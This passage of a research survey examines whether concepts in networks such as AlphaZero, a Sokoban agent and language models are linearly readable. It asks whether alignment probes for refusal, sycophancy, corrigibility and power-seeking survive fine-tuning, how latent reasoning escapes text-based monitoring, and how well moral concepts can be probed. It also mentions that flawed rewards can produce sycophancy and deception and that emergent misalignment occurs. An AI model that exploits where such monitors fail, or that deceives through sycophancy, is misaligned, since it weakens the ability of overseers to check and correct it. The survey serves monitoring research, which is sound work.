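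Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Each player had only 12 or 16 puzzles per stage, so the smallest gain was one puzzle. There was no control group that studied unrelated positions.

This work provides limited evidence about linearity because Schut and colleagues assumed that concepts are directions and searched only for directions, so they could not have found a concept with a nonlinear encoding. When they tested the method on known concepts, adding the vector for a strategic theme to the hidden state made AlphaZero solve more puzzles on that theme, and the effect was largest for the vectors that best separated new examples. Therefore, at least some directions in a network that never learned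 from human games influence its moves in the way their labels imply.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied comes closer to learning from reward alone, because no tree search supplies its target moves. It is a recurrent network with three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of an 8-by-8 board. Bush and colleagues probed for two concepts about the agent's future: the direction from which it will next step onto a square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Both can also take the value "never".

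A linear probe that used only the 32 numbers for a square predicted both concepts far better than a probe on the raw board. Including the neighbouring squares hardly improved the predictions. Together, the predictions for all the squares form a plan, with connected paths that usually lead from boxes to targets. When the agent had to stand still for five steps before its first move, its plans became more accurate during the wait.

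To test whether the agent uses these plans, they built levels with a short and a long solution. They then added the probe's vectors to the agent's hidden state to mark the short route as "never" and start the agent on the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates in percent, with random vectors of similar length for comparison.

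| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The probe vectors did better than random vectors in every layer, although the results for random vectors had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points across sets.

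The final readout cannot explain these directions, because the agent has only a handful of moves, while the plan consists of two facts about each of 64 squares. The cause must lie in the computation that leads up to the move. The architecture probably contributes, since the network applies the same weights at every square and can therefore reuse one vector for "push left" across the board. The agent's plans were linearly readable even though it learned from its own purposeful play, the kind of data that made joint angles harder to recover in the robot-arm experiment with latent prediction. However, these plans directly determine what the agent does next, and the experiment did not look for concepts irrelevant to the agent's success.

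### What a value-equivalent model can leave out

Some agents learn a world model from reward and plan with it. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much of the world such a model must capture. Planning with a value function $v$, which assigns an expected total reward to each state, relies on the update

$$(T_\pi v)(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\big]$$

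where the policy $\pi$ chooses the action $a$, $s'$ is the state that follows, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and value functions if they give the same updates for all of them.

Suppose a door leads to a red room with probability 0.8, a blue room with probability 0.1, and a pit with probability 0.1. Both rooms have value 1 and the pit has value 0. A model that swaps the probabilities of the two rooms still gives the correct expected value, 0.9, so the error does not affect planning and the model does not need to distinguish red from blue. If a second task makes only the red room valuable, the swap changes the expected value from 0.8 to 0.1.

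Grimm and colleagues proved that the set of equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and value functions. With $S$ states, $N$ actions, $m$ sufficiently different policies and $k$ independent value functions, the remaining freedom in the model's transition probabilities has at most

$$S\,(SN-mk)$$

dimensions. For ten states and four actions, four policies and five value functions leave up to 200 dimensions. Ten value functions leave none, so only the true model remains.

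MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learns its own model of the game. It predicts rewards, values and moves from a sequence of hidden states, but *Self-Consistent Models and Values* (2021) points out that no part of its loss requires a predicted hidden state to match the one the encoder later computes from the actual observation. LeWorldModel, by contrast, is trained to make them match. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) describes a proof that a simplified version of MuZero's loss is an upper bound on a measure of how far a model is from value equivalence, so lowering the loss brings the model closer to equivalence but not necessarily to a full description of the game. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) states that when planning in a model's hidden states improves behaviour, those states contain what matters for the task but need not be "semantically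 transparent".

### Why general agents must model their environment

An agent that can pursue many goals can discard less information. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that one can recover an environment's transition probabilities from the choices of any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals. The result holds however the agent learned, including from reward.

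The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a door opens with some unknown probability $p$ when the agent pushes it. The agent's goal is to push the door 100 times and, by its very first action, commit to one of two outcomes: the door opens at most $k$ times, or it opens more than $k$ times. A competent agent picks the likelier outcome. If it switches from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$" when $k$ reaches 70, then $p$ must be about 0.7. For goals with up to $n$ steps and an agent whose success rate falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction $\delta$, the error in the estimate is at most

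$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The goal has 201 steps because each of the 100 pushes counts as two, one for reaching the door and one for seeing the outcome, and the opening commitment adds one. With $p=0.7$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most about 0.05.

In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error even though the agent failed completely at some goals. They also proved that the choices of an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes give no information about these probabilities, so such an agent need not have learned them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the main result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they cannot fully observe.

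The theorem establishes that the information must be present in some form, but neither proof addresses linear directions. The recovery procedure uses only the agent's choices, not its hidden states. An agent that stored its answers in an enormous lookup table would satisfy the theorem without having any concept directions, so the presence of the information is necessary but not sufficient for a probe to succeed.

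### When many tasks make factors linear

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, tested whether a network that learns many tasks at once represents underlying factors linearly. They started with five factors and scrambled them into a high-dimensional code in which only about 4% of the units were active at a time. They then trained a network on yes-or-no tasks, each of which required it to decide which side of a random flat boundary the factors lay on. For the linearity test, they fitted a linear readout on one half of the factor space and applied it to the other half.

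With a single task, the hidden states collapsed onto one line that encoded only the answer. With two tasks, a flat, two-dimensional structure began to appear. With at least as many tasks as factors, the readouts also worked on the untested half, as they would if each factor had a direction. Johnston and Fusi obtained similar representations with reinforcement learning.

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, proved a version of this result for networks that receive noisy observations over time. Let $\mu$ be the best estimate of the factors after $t$ observations with noise $\sigma$. A network that reports accurate probabilities gives task $i$, with boundary $c_i\cdot x=b_i$ and $c_i$ of length 1, the probability

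$$p_i=\Phi\!\left(\frac{c_i\cdot\mu-b_i}{\sigma/\sqrt t}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. Each probability therefore reveals how far the estimate lies from one boundary, and with as many independent boundaries as factors, one can solve for $\mu$.

In an example with two factors and an uncertainty $\sigma/\sqrt t$ of 0.1, the tasks are "is $x_1>0$?" and "is $0.6x_1+0.8x_2>0$?". If the network gives probabilities of 0.84 and 0.5, the estimate lies 0.1 beyond the first boundary and exactly on the second, so $\mu=(0.1,\ -0.075)$. Without noise, both probabilities would be 0 or 1 and would show only which side of each boundary the point is on. The readout makes $\mu$ approximately linear in the hidden state. The network computes each probability by applying a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, to a linear score, and recovering $\mu$ applies $\Phi^{-1}$,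 which nearly undoes the sigmoid because $\Phi$ has almost the same shape.

The theorem requires accurate probabilities, and reward doesn't always produce them. An agent that earns 1 for every correct answer does best by always giving the likelier one. This pushes its action probabilities towards 0 and 1, which removes the information about distance from the boundary. An agent might instead learn the expected reward of each answer, which equals $p_i$, and read it out linearly. The formula then implies that the distance increases nonlinearly with the readout, though a linear classifier could still separate the two sides of the boundary.

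Vafidis and colleagues tested their theory only with supervised training, so the evidence that reward can produce the same structure comes from Johnston and Fusi, whose networks had noiseless inputs and artificial factors. In their one-task case, everything but the answer disappeared. Chess has a single reward, but playing it well requires solving many different subproblems. These may affect the network as separate tasks would, which would help explain why AlphaZero's hidden states contain so much more than the next move.

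## Reinforcement learning and latent reasoning after text pretraining

AlphaZero and the Sokoban agent learned without text, but today's reasoning models learn first from text and then from reward, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero did. Many of their concept directions already exist when reward training begins. That training could weaken or rotate them, so an honesty probe fitted beforehand might no longer work.

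Developers have two main ways to adapt a text-trained model to a task such as mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on worked solutions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own solutions and a program scores them, for example by comparing the final answer with the correct one. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of solutions to each problem and calculates the advantage of each from its reward $R_i$:

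$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

If 4 of 16 solutions are correct and earn a reward of 1, each correct one gets a normalized reward of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, their rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from the problem.

### Seven alignment concepts after fine-tuning

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, used supervised fine-tuning and reward training to train four instruction-tuned models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics or programming. They then tested the models on 15 aspects of alignment, such as refusing harmful requests and not inventing facts. Supervised fine-tuning shifted the scores by 4.96 percentage points on average, and reward training by 1.53. Of 60 combinations of model and metric, they classified 18 as shifted after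 supervised fine-tuning and 3 after reward training. All three shifts after reward training were in Llama 3.1 8B, which resisted manipulative prompts better and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but hallucinated more.

They also examined seven concepts inside the models: refusal, sycophancy, stereotype, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), self-awareness, power-seeking, and coordination with other AI systems. For each concept, they recorded hidden states for contrasting examples, such as sycophantic and non-sycophantic continuations, and took the difference between the two averages, $\mu_{\text{pos}}$ and $\mu_{\text{neg}}$. They then compared the length of this difference before and after training:

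$$\frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{pos}}-\mu_{\text{neg}}\rVert_{\text{after}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{pos}}-\mu_{\text{neg}}\rVert_{\text{before}}}$$

A ratio below 1 means that training compressed the concept. Supervised fine-tuning compressed several concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, but left stereotype and coordination fairly stable. Reward training largely preserved all seven concepts.

A compressed concept can still be easy to read. In Qwen2.5-3B, the ratio for refusal was 0.87 after a mildly restrained form of supervised fine-tuning. Suppose the two groups of hidden states are normally distributed, with means four standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between the means classifies 97.7% of examples correctly. If the gap shrinks to 0.87 of its size and the spread stays the same, the accuracy is still 95.9%. Even with a ratio of 1, a probe fitted before training would fail if the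 difference kept its length but pointed in a new direction.

Changes in the ratio correlated with changes in behaviour, with absolute correlations ranging from 0.57 for coordination to 0.95 for power-seeking. The correlations were negative for sycophancy and power-seeking, so anyone using the ratio as a warning signal would have to work out what a shrinking gap means for each concept. The data points were checkpoints from several training runs. The correlations are less certain than they look, because checkpoints from the same run are not independent and Elcock and colleagues ran each combination of model, method and task only once.

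The starting models had already gone through alignment training, so a refusal direction may come from that stage as much as from text pretraining. The experiment shows which directions survive a further stage of training, but not which earlier stage produced them.

### Features, neighbours and old probes

Comparing averages works only for concepts that researchers choose in advance. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used a sparse crosscoder instead. This is a network that learns a single dictionary of features for two models, with few features active on any one token. Each feature has a vector $d$ in each model, and the tuned model's share of the feature is

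$$\frac{\lVert d_{\text{tuned}}\rVert_1}{\lVert d_{\text{original}}\rVert_1+\lVert d_{\text{tuned}}\rVert_1}$$

where $\lVert d\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. A share of 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally, a share near 1 that only the tuned model uses it, and a share near 0 that the tuned model has lost it.

Shi and colleagues trained one copy each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B with supervised fine-tuning and another with reward training, all on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. Most features had a share near 0.5 in every case. Supervised fine-tuning also produced many features with shares above 0.8 and some near 0, whereas reward training produced few of either. The same contrast appeared in Llama 3.1 8B. Supervised fine-tuning also affected abilities outside mathematics more than reward training did. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on CommonsenseQA,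 a test of everyday knowledge, fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after supervised fine-tuning, but only to 76.1% after reward training.

They then looked for features that help the reward-trained models outside mathematics and found 50 in the smaller model and 16 in the larger. Setting these features to zero lowered the reward-trained models' accuracy by 14 to 46 percentage points, and amplifying them raised the original models' accuracy by 13 to 56 points. But these tests used only questions that the original model had answered wrongly and the reward-trained model correctly. Any disturbance could therefore only lower the reward-trained model's score and raise the original model's, so part of the effect comes from how the questions were chosen.

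A crosscoder describes hidden states as sums of directions, so it cannot show whether a concept has become nonlinear. Fitting a probe before training and applying it unchanged afterwards tests a monitor more directly. In *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear probe for news topics in this way and found that it transferred better across reward training than across supervised fine-tuning.

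Reward training also left the overall arrangement of the hidden states nearly the same, but it changed which states were nearest to each other. For each token, Chan and colleagues listed the ten nearest neighbours before and after training, then divided the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours in the two lists combined. The average was 0.48 for reward training and 0.07 for supervised fine-tuning. If every token had the average value, about 6.5 of the ten neighbours would be shared after reward training and about 1.3 after supervised fine-tuning.

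A probe can give the same outputs even after training changes which tokens are nearest neighbours. Suppose a probe reads only the first coordinate, and three tokens have hidden states $(1,\ 0)$, $(1,\ 0.1)$ and $(1,\ 0.3)$. If training moves the second token to $(1,\ 0.4)$, the third token becomes the first one's nearest neighbour, but the probe still outputs 1 for all three.

The comparison favoured reward training because it was applied second, to the fine-tuned model. Supervised fine-tuning had already turned a mathematics model into a reasoning model, so reward training may have had less to change. News topics are also easy to recognise from individual words, so a probe for honesty or power-seeking would be a harder test.

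Even reward training on a narrow task can change how a model represents particular concepts. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) tracked 18 concepts from school mathematics, such as arithmetic operations and units of measurement, while they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 500 problems. For each concept, they measured the largest cosine distance between any example and the concept's average direction. This distance barely changed for most concepts, but for "minute" it fell from 0.71 to 0.59 in the final layer. A single extreme example can determine this measure, so the change may be less general than it appears. The model's accuracy also rose only from 51.2% to 53.6%, so the experiment is a weak test of how much reward training can change a representation.

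Reward training can also reduce the number of directions a model uses. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured the effective rank of hidden states in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3.1 through supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences and finally reward training. The rank rose during the first two stages and fell during the third. This contraction could degrade concepts encoded along minor directions, which can matter for performance. In OLMo-2-7B, keeping only the ten leading directions cut accuracy on science questions from 97% to 16%, whereas removing those ten hardly changed it.

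### Why reward training changes so little

It is tempting to conclude that reward protects a model's concepts while next-token prediction damages them. But the runs differed in several other ways.

| Experiment | Method | Penalty for leaving the starting model | Learning rate | Length | Source of solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven concepts, mathematics | Reward | 0.005 | 0.000005 | 150 steps | The model itself |
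| Seven concepts, mathematics | Supervised | None | 0.00002 | 351 steps | Reference solutions |
| Seven concepts, programming | Reward | 0.005 | 0.000005 | 200 steps | The model itself |
| Seven concepts, programming | Supervised | None | 0.00001 | 420 steps | Reference solutions |
| Crosscoder comparison | Reward | None | 0.000001 | One pass over the data | The model itself |
| Crosscoder comparison | Supervised | None | 0.00005 | One pass over the data | A larger model |

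The penalty is a multiple $\beta$ of the KL divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's next-token probabilities $p$ have moved from the starting model's probabilities $q$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

With two possible tokens, changing their probabilities from 50:50 to 60:40 gives a divergence of 0.02. A run with this penalty trains the model to earn reward and also to keep its predictions close to those of a text-trained network.

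Elcock and colleagues tested the penalty's effect by adding it to supervised fine-tuning in two of their models. As $\beta$ rose from 0 to 0.05, 0.10 and 0.50, the average shift in behaviour fell from 4.68 percentage points to 4.26, 3.80 and 2.29. The ratio for refusal in Qwen2.5-3B recovered from 0.87 at the lowest penalty to 0.92 at higher ones. A penalty can therefore protect concept directions without any reward. But it cannot fully explain the difference between the methods, because Shi and colleagues found the same difference with the penalty switched off.

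Differences in step size are harder to rule out. Elcock and colleagues used AdamW, whose steps depend mainly on the learning rate and much less on the size of the gradient. The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps gives a rough limit on how far a weight can move. In supervised fine-tuning, the learning rate rose to the value in the table and then declined. If it declined to zero, it averaged about half that value. On this estimate, supervised fine-tuning could move a weight about five times as far as reward training on mathematics and twice as far on programming. In the crosscoder comparison, the learning rate for supervised fine-tuning was 50 times higher. Neither experiment included a run with matched step sizes, so small steps could explain much of the preservation.

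Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, found a similar contrast in the weights of published models. Between 36% and 92% of the stored weights were unchanged after reward training, compared with 0.6% to 19% after supervised fine-tuning. Rounding explains part of this. The usual storage format has no number between 1 and about 1.008, so a weight that moves from 1 to 1.003 is rounded back to 1. When they raised the learning rate for reward training, most of the weights that had appeared unchanged did change.

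Zhu and colleagues compared five models that different teams had trained with reinforcement learning from the same starting model, using different data and algorithms. The sets of changed weights overlapped more than expected by chance. Training also tended to leave unchanged the weights that matter most to the leading directions of each weight matrix, so those directions hardly rotated.

To test whether the starting model caused this pattern, they rotated parts of two layers without changing the model's outputs. After training, the changes in these layers overlapped with those from an ordinary run no more than chance would predict, while the overlap in the other layers remained high. The pattern therefore depends on the internal geometry that pretraining produced, not just on the reward.

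Zhu and colleagues also argue that reward training restrains itself even without a penalty. GRPO and similar algorithms remove the incentive to change the probability of a sampled solution by more than a set factor in one update. If the divergence between successive versions of the model is at most $K$, the change in the weights is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}$$

where $\mu$ measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to the least influential changes that the update can make. This limits each step but not the sum of all steps. A thousand small steps in the same direction could still take the model far from where it started.

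Short training is a less convincing explanation. Supervised fine-tuning on mathematics lowered Qwen2.5-3B's instruction-following score by 7.4 percentage points at the first checkpoint and by 11.8 at the last. In the main comparison by Chan and colleagues, the reward-trained model's global geometry was still largely intact after more than 3,000 steps on mathematics, code, logic puzzles and other tasks, although individual coordinates had begun to drift.

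The source of the solutions may matter more. Policy-gradient training is next-token training weighted by the advantage, so if correct solutions had a weight of 1 and wrong ones 0, the model would be trained only on its own correct solutions. In the supervised runs, the model was trained on someone else's wording, and learning that wording may require larger internal changes even when the model can already solve the problem.

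Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions, with the same learning rate and number of steps as the reward training, would be a control that separates these explanations. If the concept directions survived equally well, their survival would not depend on the reward.

Success in mathematics or programming also does not depend on refusal, sycophancy or power-seeking, so the reward gave little incentive to change how the models represent these concepts. Elcock and colleagues point to other work in which flawed rewards produced sycophancy and deception. A monitor would be most useful in such cases, but the survival of its directions under a harmless reward is weak evidence that they would survive a flawed one.

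### Reasoning without written tokens

A reward-trained model usually still writes out its reasoning as text and reads each token back in as its next input. Latent reasoning skips the token and feeds in the last hidden state itself:

$$\text{input}_{k}=h_{k-1}$$

After a fixed number of such steps, the model returns to text and writes its answer. A hidden state can carry more information than a single token, but nobody can follow the reasoning by reading the output. A monitor would need probes or other ways to decode the hidden states.

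Current latent reasoning methods begin with written reasoning. Coconut starts with a model that writes out its reasoning, then replaces the written steps one after another with latent vectors. CODI trains written and latent reasoning together and aligns the two at the hidden state of a key token. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied Coconut-type models, in which the latent vectors have no targets of their own and are shaped only by the next-token loss on the visible text.

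Chang and colleagues found that a linear map could predict the hidden states of written reasoning steps from the latent vectors. The map raised the cosine similarity by 0.61. When they passed the latent vectors through the model's normal readout, the top token was correct 38% of the time. They conclude that the vectors are compressed versions of the written steps. But latent vectors and written steps for the same problem both depend on the question, so a map could succeed partly by carrying over information about it.

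The interventions showed that the answers depended little on these readable vectors. Removing all of them changed only 10.7% of the answers. Replacing them with the vectors from another problem changed 2.5%, whereas replacing written reasoning in the same way changed 95%. Small edits to the vectors changed more answers, 22% to 24%, but Chang and colleagues had designed those edits to make the correct answer more likely. The latent vectors can therefore still affect the later computation.

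*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) examined the same problem by stopping Coconut and CODI models before they had used all six latent steps. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent steps as with all six. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of it before their answers settled. Some earlier work had explained the latent models' success on these puzzles as a parallel search through many possible paths. The early answers show that the latent steps are not necessary for any such search.

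The latent models had also learned from worked solutions, which the models trained to answer directly had not seen. To remove this advantage, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each model to answer directly, reason in writing and reason in latent steps. On the logic puzzles, the accuracy of direct answers and latent reasoning differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. On arithmetic problems, latent reasoning ranged from 5.9 points more accurate than answering directly to 2.4 points less accurate.

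In the original latent models, early stopping did change answers on arithmetic, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe used those problems to test whether the reasoning steps could be read from the latent vectors. In one problem, the model had to work out how long someone spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. Projecting the latent vectors onto the unembedding vectors gave "30", "40" and "70" as top tokens at successive stages, matching the written solution. For each vector, they kept the ten highest-scoring tokens, then searched these for a complete solution in which every number appeared before the result that used it. They found one for 65% to 93% of the correctly answered problems.

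With ten candidates at each position, a search can sometimes find a solution by chance. A second method therefore proposed steps without knowing the solution, then changed the problem and checked whether the decoded numbers changed as expected. This produced a verified line of reasoning for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones, so a monitor based on this method would work less well when the model's answer is wrong.

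### Networks without text pretraining

Neither kind of experiment can show whether a network that never learned from text would have readable concepts. Reward training that preserves more of the existing directions gives less evidence about which directions reward would create. In the rotation experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the pretrained geometry steered the weight changes. A network with random initial weights lacks that geometry, so the same reward could shape it very differently.

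Decoding latent reasoning depends on text in two other ways. The models learned from written solutions, and their hidden states are translated back into numbers with the same vectors the models use to produce text. A world model trained on video has neither, so the success rates on arithmetic don't indicate how readable its hidden states would be. The Sokoban agent is a closer comparison because it refined its plans internally without learning from text. Probes could read those plans because researchers could use the agent's later moves to label the plans.

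## What the evidence implies for moral concepts

The Sokoban agent's later moves served as labels for its plans, but an agent's later moves cannot serve as labels for harm or betrayal. Whether an event was a betrayal depends on promises, intentions and how people see them. The most direct measurements of moral concepts in hidden states therefore come from language models and use human judgements of text as labels.

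### Moral foundations in language models

Two studies from 2026 took their concepts from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care versus harm, fairness versus cheating, loyalty versus betrayal, authority versus disobedience, and sanctity versus degradation. Some versions add liberty. A rival account holds that all moral judgement is based on perceived harm.

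Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each foundation, they took about 200 one-sentence scenarios and subtracted the average hidden state for breaches of mere convention from the average for the moral scenarios. They then projected the hidden states of Reddit posts, which people had labelled by foundation, onto this direction. They measured separation as the distance between the scores of moral posts and control posts, in units of the within-group standard deviation.

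All five foundations had a direction in all seven base models, but the separations were small, between 0.16 and 0.71. Authority had the highest median separation (0.39) and loyalty the lowest (0.24). If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between them would classify 53% of posts correctly at a separation of 0.16 and 64% at 0.71, compared with 50% for guessing. Yu and colleagues chose the layer with the largest separation on these same posts, which somewhat inflates the separations.

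*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports much higher scores on an easier test. It used three OLMo models and 40 pairs of sentences for each of six foundations. Each pair matched a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. Linear probes trained on 32 pairs reached 100% accuracy on the other eight in at least one layer. With only 16 test sentences, a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%.

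The probes in OLMo-2 1B already scored at least 94% in the first layer, so much of the signal probably comes from individual words. The model still learned that signal in training, since average accuracy rose from 51% before training to 73% after 1,000 steps and 97% after 5,000. The gap between these scores and the Reddit results arises because Yu and colleagues built their directions from tidy scenarios and applied them to posts that people had written for other purposes, which is the kind of text a monitor would face.

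Yu and colleagues conclude that next-token prediction on natural language is enough to produce moral structure. The presence of the directions in their base models, before instruction tuning, supports this. But every model in both studies was trained by next-token prediction, so neither study can separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the text.

Instruction tuning changed the directions differently in each model family. It raised the separation for care by 0.35 in Llama 3.1 8B and lowered it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. In the base Llama model, moral posts scored below the control posts in 33% of layers, the reverse of what the direction should produce. After instruction tuning, this happened in 4% of layers.

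Steering gave cleaner results. Yu and colleagues added each direction to the hidden state at seven strengths while the model rated statements from a moral questionnaire on a five-point scale. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, the rating for the target foundation rose almost linearly with steering strength. Steering also shifted answers about political ideology as surveys of people would suggest, with loyalty, authority and sanctity linked to conservatism.

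### How many dimensions morality takes up

If all moral content lay along a single direction, the probes for the six foundations would point the same way. Reblitz-Richardson found an average cosine of 0.26 between them in OLMo-2 1B. For $k$ directions of length 1 with an average cosine of $\bar c$, all about equally far apart, the leading shared direction accounts for a share of

$$\frac{1+(k-1)\,\bar c}{k}$$

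of their total squared length. With $k=6$ and $\bar c=0.26$ this gives 38%, compared with 17% for perpendicular directions and 100% for identical ones. The foundations therefore have something in common, but most of each direction is its own.

Reblitz-Richardson also built probes in the same way for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, and their average cosine was only 0.013. The common part may still not be specifically moral, because moral sentences also tend to be emotional, and the study did not include matched sentences that were emotional but not moral. This concern is weaker for the scenarios that Yu and colleagues used, because the moral ones were not consistently more negative in tone than the conventional ones.

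Neither study can show how many dimensions morality takes up as a whole, because six probes span at most six. Reblitz-Richardson's results on dilemmas suggest that the foundations miss much of morality. Probes for dilemmas that set two foundations against each other, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to ease a dying patient's pain, had only about 12% of their squared length in the plane of those two foundations, compared with 4% for mismatched foundations. Some of the rest reflects writing style, since the dilemmas were short narratives and the other sentences were plain statements. Some is probably noise, because each dilemma probe was trained on 16 pairs in 2,048 dimensions.

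The directions also depend on who wrote the sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson derived directions for the same foundations from a second, independent set of scenarios, the two directions for each foundation had a cosine between 0.07 and 0.21. Random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the agreement is greater than chance, but it is too weak to show that a foundation such as loyalty has a single direction.

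Betrayal is a difficult case in both studies. Posts about loyalty and posts about authority were barely distinguishable in all 14 of Yu and colleagues' models, with separations of 0.06 to 0.27. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the separation was 0.07, compared with 0.82 between sanctity and authority. A monitor for betrayal built this way might respond just as strongly to disobedience. Loyalty and authority were also the closest pair in a middle layer of OLMo-2 1B, though their cosine was only 0.33. When Reblitz-Richardson moved loyalty probes from plain statements to dilemmas, the probes still scored the moral text above its neutral partner in over 95% of pairs. But all the scores had shifted, so the old threshold classified the sentences little better than chance.

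The evidence is stronger for care. Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into a few active features from a large dictionary, and found separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress in Llama 3.1 8B.

### The readable-values argument

Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and machine learning, argues that moral concepts should be easy for AI systems to learn. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), an essay by Millidge, proposes that human values are mostly social constructs, which people learn largely from language and store as webs of association in "an approximately linear vector space". In this account, the geometry of the space depends mainly on the training data, meaning culture and personal history, and reward attaches good or bad associations to the concepts. In a forum comment under the name beren, Millidge compares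 the learning process to text prediction. The essay is mainly about the brain, and Millidge calls it speculative and probably wrong in many details.

A later essay, *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), adds that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. One piece of evidence is that reward models, which score a language model's answers, are often much smaller and easier to train than the model they score. This evidence is weaker when the reward model is a small addition to a network that has already learned from text, because the addition's size then reflects only how much is needed to pick out concepts the network has already learned.

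*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* makes the more limited claim that models plausibly acquire human-like representations of harmlessness and honesty early on because developers first train them on a vast amount of human writing.

A forum post, *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, tries to put numbers on the simplicity of values. It uses a bound by Abbeel and Ng on how many demonstrations a learner needs in order to match an expert whose reward is a weighted sum of $k$ features:

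$$m\ \ge\ \frac{2k}{\big(\epsilon(1-\gamma)\big)^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the tolerated shortfall, $\delta$ is the chance of failure and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. With $\epsilon=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is about 21 billion demonstrations for a thousand features and about 120 million for ten. That many demonstrations are sufficient, but a learner might need far fewer, so the bound cannot establish the post's conclusion that values are learnable only if they have few dimensions.

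The formula also assumes that the learner already has the features. One commenter on the post pointed to "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, becomes malicious in general. Since one or a few directions often control this, the commenter inferred that a tiny subspace holds the model's understanding of morality. Another replied that a model probably has only a few directions for "elephant" too, yet nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single number. The direction records how strongly the concept applies, and the rest of the network contains its meaning.

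The elephant objection is right about what a direction contains, but the case for monitoring mostly still holds, because a direction can be useful even if the concept can't be derived from it, just as a thermometer is useful to someone who couldn't derive the theory of heat from it. The objection matters more for networks that never learned from text. If the direction is only a pointer, the network must have learned the concept in some other way, and Millidge attributes the concept to language and culture.

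### What has to hold for other training objectives

The argument applies beyond text prediction only if the data contain information about the concept, the objective rewards keeping that information, and the network stores it linearly.

Text is unusually explicit about moral concepts because people name betrayals, condemn them and argue over them. Images carry some of what language describes. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compared 14 DINO image encoders, trained without labels or text, with 23 language models on the names of 161 kinds of object. Their nearest neighbours overlapped by 0.215, compared with 0.014 for a shuffled baseline. Objects are a favourable case because photographs show them directly. A photograph can show a knife and a wound, but it seldom shows whether the person holding the knife is a surgeon or an attacker.

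Including a concept in the training data doesn't help if the network can discard it without doing worse on its training objective. A text predictor lowers its loss by keeping any information that affects later words. Latent prediction favours information that two views share, and combinations of lasting factors can displace a factor that changes quickly. Reward training favours retaining information in the final layer only if it affects the choice of action, and in earlier layers only if it helps compute that choice.

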